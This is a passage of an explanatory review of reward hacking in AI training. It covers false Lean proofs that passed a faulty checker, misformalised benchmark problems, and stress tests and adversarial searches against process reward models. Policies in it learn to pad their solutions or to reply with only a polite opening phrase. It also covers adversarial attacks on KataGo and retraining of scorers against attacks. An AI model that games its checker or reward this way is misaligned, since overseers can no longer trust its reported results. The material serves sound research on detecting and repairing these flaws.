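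Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained language models to write Lean proofs, giving a reward of 1 if Lean verified the proof and 0 otherwise. Their 671-billion-parameter model solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. A 7-billion-parameter version solved 13 that the larger model had not. The researchers presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and printed two of the proofs.

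On 1 May 2025, a Lean user pointed out that both proofs relied on a command called `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance (Zulip Chat Archive, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, 2025). The command searches Lean's library for a useful theorem. If it cannot complete the step, it leaves a placeholder called `sorry`, which marks a missing proof. Lean normally warns about such gaps. Rute (2025) explains that when `apply?` occurred together with a certain mismatch of types, Lean 4.9.0 gave no warning and never sent the proof to the kernel. The kernel itself had no fault, but the developers' checking software detected no error and counted the unchecked proof as correct.

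Lean users found at least three false proofs, two for Putnam problems and one for a problem in the miniF2F benchmark. The miniF2F problem was in the validation set, so its false proof did not inflate the reported test score. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model may have learned to exploit the command, which would help explain why it beat the larger one on some problems.

The training method would have encouraged this. Ren and colleagues sampled 32 proofs per problem and used GRPO, which rewards each proof relative to its group. A passing proof gets a reward of about +5.6 if it is the only one in its group to pass, but +1 if half the group passes. An exploit therefore earns the most reward on problems that the model can hardly ever solve without one.

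Lean 4.20.0 no longer has the fault, but developers often keep an old version so that their software and benchmarks continue to work. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another false proof of a Putnam problem by the smaller model. The proof server accepted the proof, and its text contained no `sorry`, but an audit of its assumptions revealed the gap.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends using a corrected version of Lean, listing the axioms behind every proof, and applying the strictest checks during training as well as in the final evaluation. Listing axioms is not enough, because in Lean 4.9.0 it would have shown nothing suspicious for the false miniF2F proof. Some Lean users therefore proposed also rechecking finished proofs with a separate program. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` by default, which blocks this exploit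 but not others. For example, Lean has a command that lets compiled code settle a step, and faults in the compiler have led to proofs of false statements.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker only establishes that a proof matches its formal statement. Somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. (For proofs in ordinary language, developers train models as verifiers, which can also misjudge the proof itself.)

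One CombiBench problem involved the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, which counts as a period of every sequence because shifting by zero places changes nothing. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could complete the proof without doing the mathematics.

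Lean's conventions for arithmetic cause similar errors. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. So a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. The software could certify the defect in 398 cases, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions were contradictory. Many versions contain the same problems and some warnings are false alarms, so these figures are not error rates.

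Faulty statements can make a prover look better or worse than it is. One ProverBench problem is false because it swaps two variables in the solution of an equation, so even a perfect prover would fail. In training, a false statement mostly wastes computation, because no attempt earns a reward. A statement with contradictory assumptions is more harmful, because training then rewards the model for looking for contradictions. A thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) describes a wrongly formalised miniF2F problem that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to solve in this way. A competing prover had not solved it, so the error would have counted in DeepSeek's favour.

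Automatic checks can find contradictions and risky arithmetic in a formal statement, but only a reader who understands the original problem can judge whether the statement means what its author intended. Reading the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. For example, one of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs of a 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad problem is about ten pages long, while the formal statement fits in three lines.

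## Stress-testing a process reward model before use

Developers can usually find the code that made a proof checker accept a false proof, but nobody can tell from the billions of parameters in a process reward model (PRM) which solutions it will overrate. Developers therefore test a PRM by examining the scores it gives to solutions. The simplest tests use a fixed set of solutions, and the most demanding train a policy against the PRM.

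### What the benchmarks measure

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 solutions written by twelve open language models, for problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. At least three people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more people checked it, and the researchers discarded the solution unless three agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, probably including many of the hardest to judge. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, as did 51.8% of those in one olympiad-level set.

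ProcessBench contains errors that models made by themselves. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) instead created particular kinds of errors. They took correct solutions from Lightman's human-labelled data and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, add flaws such as circular reasoning, a missing condition or a confident false claim. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. The best model scored 68.8, people scored 83.8, and random guessing would score 50.

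Some PRMs accept most steps, including wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of wrong ones. Despite its ProcessBench score of 73.5, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 49.0 at recognising redundant steps, which is no better than guessing. This matters because policies can learn to pad their solutions.

PRMBench scores warrant some caution because many PRMs were trained on the human-labelled data that the benchmark's solutions come from. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes such PRMs from its comparison for this reason.

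A more basic limitation is that neither benchmark includes solutions from a policy that has trained against the PRM under test. Cheng and colleagues' PRM scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best PRM in the original ProcessBench study, but every training run that relied on it alone ended in reward hacking.

Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to training results for reward models that judge whole answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight such models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on this benchmark correlated negatively with how much training improved a trusted score. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted this improvement better.

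A PRM can become less useful when the type of solution changes, even if nothing has been trained against it. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested PRMs as guides for seven language models. The PRMs helped ordinary mathematical models but not reasoning models, which write much longer chains of thought. Sometimes they made the reasoning models' results worse.

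Best-of-n results are no substitute for these benchmarks. When Song and colleagues compared seven PRMs, the ranking on PRMBench was almost unrelated to the ranking by best-of-8 accuracy (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below random guessing, but picked slightly more correct answers than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The best-of-8 results were all within 2.4 percentage points of each other, so they barely separated the PRMs.

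### Changing a solution and watching the score

A PRM should give two equally sound versions of a solution about the same score, and a clearly lower score to a version that contains an error the other lacks. Testers can check this by changing one thing at a time and comparing the scores. *reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, tests reward models that judge whole answers. It rewrites the input without changing its meaning to check whether good benchmark results come partly from overfitting. *Reward Auditor* (2025) includes changes as trivial as extra spaces around punctuation or a random username after the question.

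In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate error, in three ways. They added steps that restate or recheck earlier ones, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, and inserted phrases such as "clearly". They then measured how often a solution's score rose by more than 10%, and how far the correlation between score and correctness fell. A PRM can fail either test without failing the other. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, while scrambling the scores lowers the correlation even though the average may not change.

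| Scorer | Correlation before | After extra steps | After reordering | Scores up by over 10%, extra steps | Scores up by over 10%, reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.253 | 0.229 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.345 | 0.399 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.297 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.346 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | 0.159 | 0.114 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

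Extra steps hurt two of the PRMs most, and reordering hurt two others most. RLHFlow looks robust only because its scores had little relation to correctness even before the changes. Phrases such as "clearly" had the smallest effect, lowering the correlation by at most 0.02. Shihab and colleagues also prompted a small general language model to judge the solutions. Its correlation started at 0.340 and fell by no more than 0.014 under any of the changes.

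Plots by Shihab and colleagues show that reordering raised the scores of corrupted solutions but left those of correct solutions roughly unchanged. They nevertheless attribute the effect to noise unrelated to correctness, which would need about 1.8 times the variance of the original scores to lower Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.381 to 0.229. An error that favours bad solutions is worse than such noise because an optimiser gains from it.

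Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the effects. Adding steps to a solution can raise the mean of its step scores but not the minimum, so Qwen's 47.6% probably depends on how the experiment combined those scores. Human reviewers found that 11.3% of the reordered solutions they checked no longer made sense. They checked only 500 altered solutions of all kinds, so the set may still contain broken ones that deserved a different score.

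### Rewording and false logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three open PRMs: the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In three tiers of tests, they edited existing solutions, searched for text that would raise a flawed solution's score, and trained policies with the PRM as the only reward. They used Skywork's score for the last step, because Skywork forecasts whether a solution will succeed, and Qwen's lowest step score, because Qwen judges whether each step is correct.

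GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four changed only the style, and four should have lowered the score. In one example, it inserted an unfounded assumption that two variables were greater than 20. The table gives the average change in score for the two larger PRMs.

| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
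| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style edits changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. The PRMs detected logical errors unevenly. Qwen's scores changed sharply for most false assumptions but barely changed for many others, and an optimiser can exploit those misses. Skywork mostly did not penalise false assumptions. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised unrelated questions while Qwen did not, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen, so it is unclear which PRM handles these questions better. Some of the small drops may also come from solutions that already had low scores, since ProcessBench contains many flawed solutions.

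Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. These results support only part of that conclusion. A PRM that responded mainly to fluency would be unlikely to lower its score by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. Each PRM seems to check some things and miss others.

### Searching for text that hides an error

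Such edits reveal only the weaknesses testers thought to look for. Tiwari and colleagues therefore ran an automatic search, with access to the PRM's internal calculations, for a piece of text that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. They then added the same text to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 competition. If those scores rise too, the text exploits a general weakness in the PRM rather than a peculiarity of the solutions used in the search.

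| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Flawed 2025 solutions | With 50 added tokens | With 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 36.4 | 0.305 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 42.1 | 0.320 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 73.5 | 0.287 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The ProcessBench scores come from Zhang and colleagues. Eight solutions is a very small sample, but the result for Skywork-1.5B is too large to be an accident. No score can exceed 1, so an average of 0.924 over eight solutions means none scored below 0.39. The text that the search found was mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore", and none of it was about the problems.

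The small changes for Skywork-7B are harder to interpret because averages over eight solutions can vary a lot. For example, without any added text, Qwen's average was 0.658 for the flawed 2024 solutions and 0.287 for the 2025 ones.

Qwen appears to resist the attack, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that using the minimum step score protects it, because raising one step's score lowers others. However, the search failed even on the solutions it was optimising. With 100 added tokens, their average score fell from 0.658 to 0.437, so adding nothing would have worked better. A better search might still find text that raises the score. The test was also easier for Qwen to pass than for Skywork. Only Skywork's last score counts, and the added text came at the end of the solution, where it could affect that score directly. For Qwen, the text came before the solution, and every wrong step remained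 to keep the minimum low.

### Training a policy against the PRM

In the strongest test, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward, and tracked accuracy separately. With Skywork-1.5B as the PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen as the PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

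The policy that trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of its higher score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained one 0.641. Rewording lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472. The calculation is then

total gain = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

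gain lost through rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share due to style = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

The other 57% of the gain survives rewording and could come from anything in the content that Skywork overrates. It doesn't measure better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems hardly improved. The 43% is approximate, because rewording might slightly lower any solution's score. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions in the same way would show by how much. In the earlier test, rewording lowered Skywork-7B's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the correction is probably small, although the smaller version may be more sensitive.

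Qwen had the best ProcessBench score of the three PRMs and withstood the text search, yet the policy trained against it produced nothing useful. The text search could only add to a flawed solution, so it tested whether extra words can hide an error. A policy can also leave out the flawed steps. The opening phrase contains no error, so its minimum step score is high. Qwen scored the phrase correctly in a narrow sense, but the mistake was using a score for the absence of errors to measure progress towards a solution.

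A stress test should let the optimiser do everything it will be able to do in use, including stop early. Testers can check the most obvious case before any training by scoring an empty reply, a polite phrase and a bare introduction. If any of these scores higher than a real attempt at a hard problem, a policy trained on those scores will probably learn to produce it.

### How far these results carry over

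The policy in these experiments could solve almost no AIME problems at the start, so its low accuracy is limited evidence against the PRMs. Even if the reward had been a perfect check of final answers, the policy would have had few successes to learn from, and its accuracy might have stayed just as low. But its reward would then have stayed low too. The evidence against the PRMs is that their scores rose a lot without a comparable rise in accuracy.

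A stronger policy can improve with a PRM before it starts to exploit the PRM. Cheng and colleagues' models did so on problems they could often solve, but they too ended up giving empty or merely polite replies. The weakness of Tiwari and colleagues' policy may therefore explain why it collapsed so soon, but not why the exploit existed.

Similar failures occur outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an AI agent trained to edit videos. Its reward combined the quality of the final result with a judge's scores for individual turns. After update 30, the turn scores kept rising while the reward for the result fell. By the end, 44.1% of the agent's attempts were cut off before completion, compared with 0.3% when the reward depended only on the result. Rewarding the result as well as the turns did not prevent the problem, because the agent could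 still gain from turns that looked good but used up its budget.

The Skywork and Qwen PRMs date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores provide little evidence about the weaknesses of newer PRMs. The method still applies if testers have a reference score, such as checked answers, for the trial problems and run the trial for long enough. Cheng and colleagues' PRM would have passed a trial of 200 updates, because the failure came only at about update 270.

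## Retraining on errors an adversary finds, and what a re-test proves

Once testers have found inputs that a scorer overrates, developers can label them correctly, add them to the training data and retrain. They then have to test the repair. Replaying the old attack shows only whether the scorer now handles it, while training a new attacker against the repaired scorer shows whether related errors remain. These tests can give very different results. The clearest examples come from Go, where the result of the game shows whether the scorer was right.

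### A blind spot in a Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses both outputs to choose a move. The amount of search is measured in visits, and each visit adds one position to the tree.

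Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started with random play against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It exploited the way computer Go counts territory. KataGo passed while a few of the attacker's stones still stood in its area, so KataGo got no points for that area. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead. They added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result, and the attacker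 lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack on the patched program revealed an error that no simple rule removes. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how KataGo misses many opportunities to save the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

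More search helps KataGo surprisingly little:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The attacker used 600 visits per move and about 14% as much training computation as KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it must be winning by exploiting an error in KataGo rather than through general skill. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

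KataGo learned by playing against itself. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* estimates that such rings appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of those games, too few for the network to learn a general method.

### New attackers against a retrained KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. If the games were independent, this result puts the attacker's true win rate below about 6%, at 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to the attacker that played those games. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it then won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

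Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers:

- **Ring positions in training.** They used later KataGo networks, for which the developer had added more ring positions and raised their share to a few tenths of a percent of games.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** They retrained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. During each defence phase, 18% of games were against the latest attacker.
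- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, learns a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
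|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

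The gift attack exploited a new kind of error. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently predicting that it can recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. Training the attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

After the nine rounds, the defended network usually beat every attacker it had trained against, whereas the original KataGo had lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. Someone who tested the defended network only against the separately trained attacker at 4,096 visits would have seen the attacker win only 4% of games, and might have concluded that the defence had almost succeeded. But the attacker from the final round, which had more training, won 42% of games even with KataGo searching 16 times as much. A low win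 rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attacker's training got stuck.

The attacks after each repair look alike to a person. They differ in the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it, and people find them all about equally easy to defend against. But KataGo did not transfer what it had learned from one variant to the next. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points out that there are combinatorially many kinds of ring fight, and that training does little to push an attacker towards another kind once it has found one that works. Each round of retraining therefore covers only a small part of the problem. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers also took 18 times the computation of retraining KataGo, which limited how many variants the network could learn from.

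These networks date from 2023 and 2024, so the win rates do not carry over to current versions. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough set of attacks might still work, because defending against any fixed attack is easy, though finding a sufficiently varied set is harder.

### Attacking reward models without a final result

A Go attacker learns from the result of every game. For an open-ended answer, there is no such result to show that a reward model has overrated it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model instead. They train a language model to write answers that the target model scores highly and the second model scores very low. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the attacker's reward for an answer is

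R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the average for the starting model's answers to that prompt

R₁ − C otherwise

The constant C is large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most from answers that the second model scores very low. With a lower λ, the attacker could produce good answers that one model merely scores higher than the other.

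The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the reward model had given the worse of two answers a higher score in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model failed to penalise gibberish in the middle of long answers, and the larger one rewarded text without punctuation. Answers from a policy trained for too long against the same reward models caused scoring errors in only 18% to 24% of cases.

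To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with a good answer from the starting model as the preferred answer and an attack as the rejected one. This needs no human labels because the attacks are so reliably bad. They stopped after two rounds of retraining, when new attacks of this type no longer succeeded. Given the Go results, that is weak evidence by itself that the repaired model is reliable. The method also cannot find errors that both reward models share, because it searches for answers on which they disagree.

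Ordinary reinforcement learning is a more independent test, because the policy can raise its score by any route. With the repaired reward model, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a normal one. In a test with a trusted reference model, the policy's best result was only slightly better, so the main benefit was that its decline came later. Two rounds tripled the total computation, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacks being too similar.

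### Training a generator and a PRM together

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) alternate between training a generator, which is the attacker, and a process reward model (PRM), which is the scorer. The generator rewrites one correct step of a reference solution, and the PRM judges whether the result is correct. The generator gets +1 for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for one it catches, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM gets +1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one. Half of the solution steps the PRM trains on are correct, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator. The earlier versions are included so that the PRM doesn't forget old errors.

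The generator's errors became harder to spot as training went on. One problem uses a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, every odd number on the die doubles. If it is even, every even number halves. The task is to find the chance that the second roll is a 2. The first roll is odd with probability 1/3, and the chance of a 2 is then 1/3. It is even with probability 2/3, and the chance is then 1/6. The answer is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated both cases correctly but took their unweighted average, 1/4.

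Juneja and colleagues had four language models solve problems, using the finished PRM to choose among up to five versions of each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best competing PRM, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian entrance examination. Averaging the scores in their results table gives smaller gains of about 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench, with the largest gain, 5.2 points, on OlympiadBench. On the benchmark most like its training data, the PRM did slightly worse than its competitor.

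Training a 12-billion-parameter model with the PRM as the reward also raised its score on a standard set of competition problems from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward was a check of the final answer. These results show that the PRM helps with new problems. Training a new generator against the finished PRM would test more directly how many errors remain.

The choice of attacks also limits what the PRM can learn. A program determines whether each rewritten step is wrong by comparing its formulas, numbers and wording with the original, so the rewritten step has to stay close to the original and be between half and twice as long. The PRM therefore never trains on the padded or empty solutions that policies have learned to write in other experiments. It also missed errors in solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold, such as a test for alternating series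 applied to a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too small to produce such errors.

They also prove that the game between generator and PRM has an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof concerns idealised strategies, and they do not claim that training a neural network reaches this equilibrium. Even if it did, the PRM would be ready only for attacks the generator is allowed to make.

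### Sorting attacks by type and size

An attacker that keeps only its best result tends to produce many versions of the same trick. Shihab and Afrin instead store the strongest attack found for each combination of five edit types and five edit sizes, in an archive of 25 cells. The edits add a confident conclusion, extra checking steps, authoritative language or repetitions of the answer, or change the final number to a nearby one. The search makes a new attack by picking a stored one and changing its type or moving its size up or down a level. It keeps the new attack if it beats the one already in the cell for that type and size.

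Shihab and Afrin tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, on 107 solutions to grade-school problems, with 45 candidate edits for each. An edit counted as an exploit only if the original solution was right, the edited one ended in a wrong answer, and the model gave the edited one a higher score. They found 44 exploits when they averaged the step scores, the largest of which raised the score by 0.294, and one when they used the minimum step score.

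Most of the strongest attacks padded the solution with checking steps, which explains the difference between the mean and the minimum. To test whether the deceptive wording mattered, Shihab and Afrin tried meaningless filler and restatements of the question, with a wrong final number. These produced 47 exploits, whereas three kinds of error without padding produced none. Adding steps that the PRM rated highly was therefore enough to raise its score, even without a persuasive argument.

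The number of exploits can be misleading without their size. A second PRM, from the RLHFlow project, had 645 exploits under the mean, but none raised the score by more than 0.005. On harder problems, using the minimum only reduced Qwen's exploits from 41 to 19, but the largest score gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020.

### How much the repair changed

Shihab and Afrin first trained the PRM to lower its scores for the archived exploits. A new search then found one exploit instead of 44, with a gain of only 0.0012. But they had not matched the attacks before and after this training, so they ran a stricter test. They used 53 problems to find exploits and retrain the PRM, and attacked it on 54 other problems before and after retraining. The training objective pushed each wrong solution's score below that of the correct original by a margin, while keeping scores for ordinary solutions close to their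 old values.

| Training data for the repair | Problems with an exploit, of 54 | Largest gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8 (0.148) | 0.333 |
| Attacks from the archive, three runs | 2 to 4 (0.037–0.074) | 0.177–0.212 |
| Random attacks, exhaustive search or strongest attacks only | 2 (0.037) | 0.166–0.191 |
| Ordinary solutions only | 8 (0.148) | 0.333 |

The repair removed at least half of the exploits, but the worst remaining attack kept up to about two-thirds of its original force.

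In one control, further training on ordinary solutions had no effect, so the improvement came from the attacks. In another, random attacks worked at least as well as those from the archive, even though their repair sets contained fewer examples. With only 25 cells, trying every combination takes little compute, so the careful search adds little. An archive may be more useful when there are too many combinations to try, but this experiment doesn't test that. Here it is mainly useful as a record of which kinds of attack the testers tried and how strong each one was.

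The repaired PRM ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably than before, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities because they rose for both kinds of solution. The repair used only exploits that add checking steps, so the results do not show whether retraining on one type of exploit protects against another. Shihab and Afrin also tried attacks with new wording, but these hardly worked even on the original PRM.

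### What coverage can certify

Suppose testers have repaired 96% of the cells in an archive. It is tempting to conclude that the worst remaining attack must be small. Shihab and Afrin prove that this does not follow. Let the severity of a cell be the largest gain in score that any attack in it can achieve. If a share ρ of the cells has severity at most ε after the repair, and no other cell exceeds U, then

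average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U

Repairing 24 of 25 cells to 0.02 and leaving one at 0.6 gives an average of about 0.043 (0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.6), but the worst case is still 0.6. The average would be informative if attacks came from random cells, but an optimiser searches for the cell with the highest gain.

They illustrated this with an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew, scaled so that the worst was 1. They ran a search over the grid and counted every cell it reached as repaired.

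| Share of cells repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Going from 55% to 82% did not reduce the worst case, because the search still had not reached the worst cell.

A limit on the worst case requires a way to measure how far apart two attacks are. Shihab and Afrin's second result uses two quantities. The covering radius r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the gain in score can change per unit of distance. If no tested attack gains more than ε, then

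worst gain ≤ ε + L × r

Every possible attack is within distance r of a tested one. The tested attack gains at most ε, and moving a distance of r can add at most L × r, so no attack can gain more than ε + L × r.

As an illustration, they set the distance between two cells to 1 if their edit types differ, plus a quarter for each level of difference in size. The steepest change they observed gave L = 0.46, and they assumed that the repair would reduce ε to 0.02. Testing the 20 strongest of the 25 cells leaves at least one edit type untested, so r is 1 and the limit is 0.48, which is higher than the largest gain they had found before any repair. Testing all 25 cells reduces r to 0 and the limit to 0.02.

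Shihab and Afrin stress that 0.02 is not a real guarantee. Two attacks in the same cell have a distance of zero by this measure, even if they use different wording on different problems. The true L may be larger than the steepest change anyone has observed, and a cell may still contain an exploit after a search finds none.

A better distance would be hard to find, because tiny changes can matter a lot. In Go, one stone can decide whether a ring is closed. If KataGo judges the open ring correctly and the closed one wrongly, adding that stone raises its error from almost nothing to enough to lose the game. L is then so large that the formula gives no useful limit unless testers check nearly every position. Deleting the word "not" from a proof can have the same effect on a PRM. For now, a re-test supports a narrower claim, such as that an attacker with less than 5% of KataGo's training computation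 won 4% of its games at 4,096 visits.

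## Measuring where further optimisation starts to do harm

A flawed scorer can still be useful if the optimisation stops before the flaws outweigh the gains. Developers look for that point by tracking a reference score and finding its peak. The peak's position depends on the optimiser, the scorer and the reference score used.

### A large model in place of people

The standard method comes from Gao and colleagues, who used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had this 6-billion-parameter model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and used the comparisons to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed as the KL divergence from the initial policy increased.

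On average, the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score over the starting model. The curves fit

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

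Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so it reaches the peak at about 1,400 candidates.

| Candidates | KL divergence in nats | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

The curve is flat near the top. Picking the best of 100 candidates gets 94% of the possible gain, and going from 1,400 candidates to 60,000 loses only 7% of it. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model by running longer.

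The peak is also harder to predict for reinforcement learning, because a small error in estimating β moves it a lot. With α = 1, the peak is at 20 nats if β = 0.4 and at 106 nats if β = 0.3.

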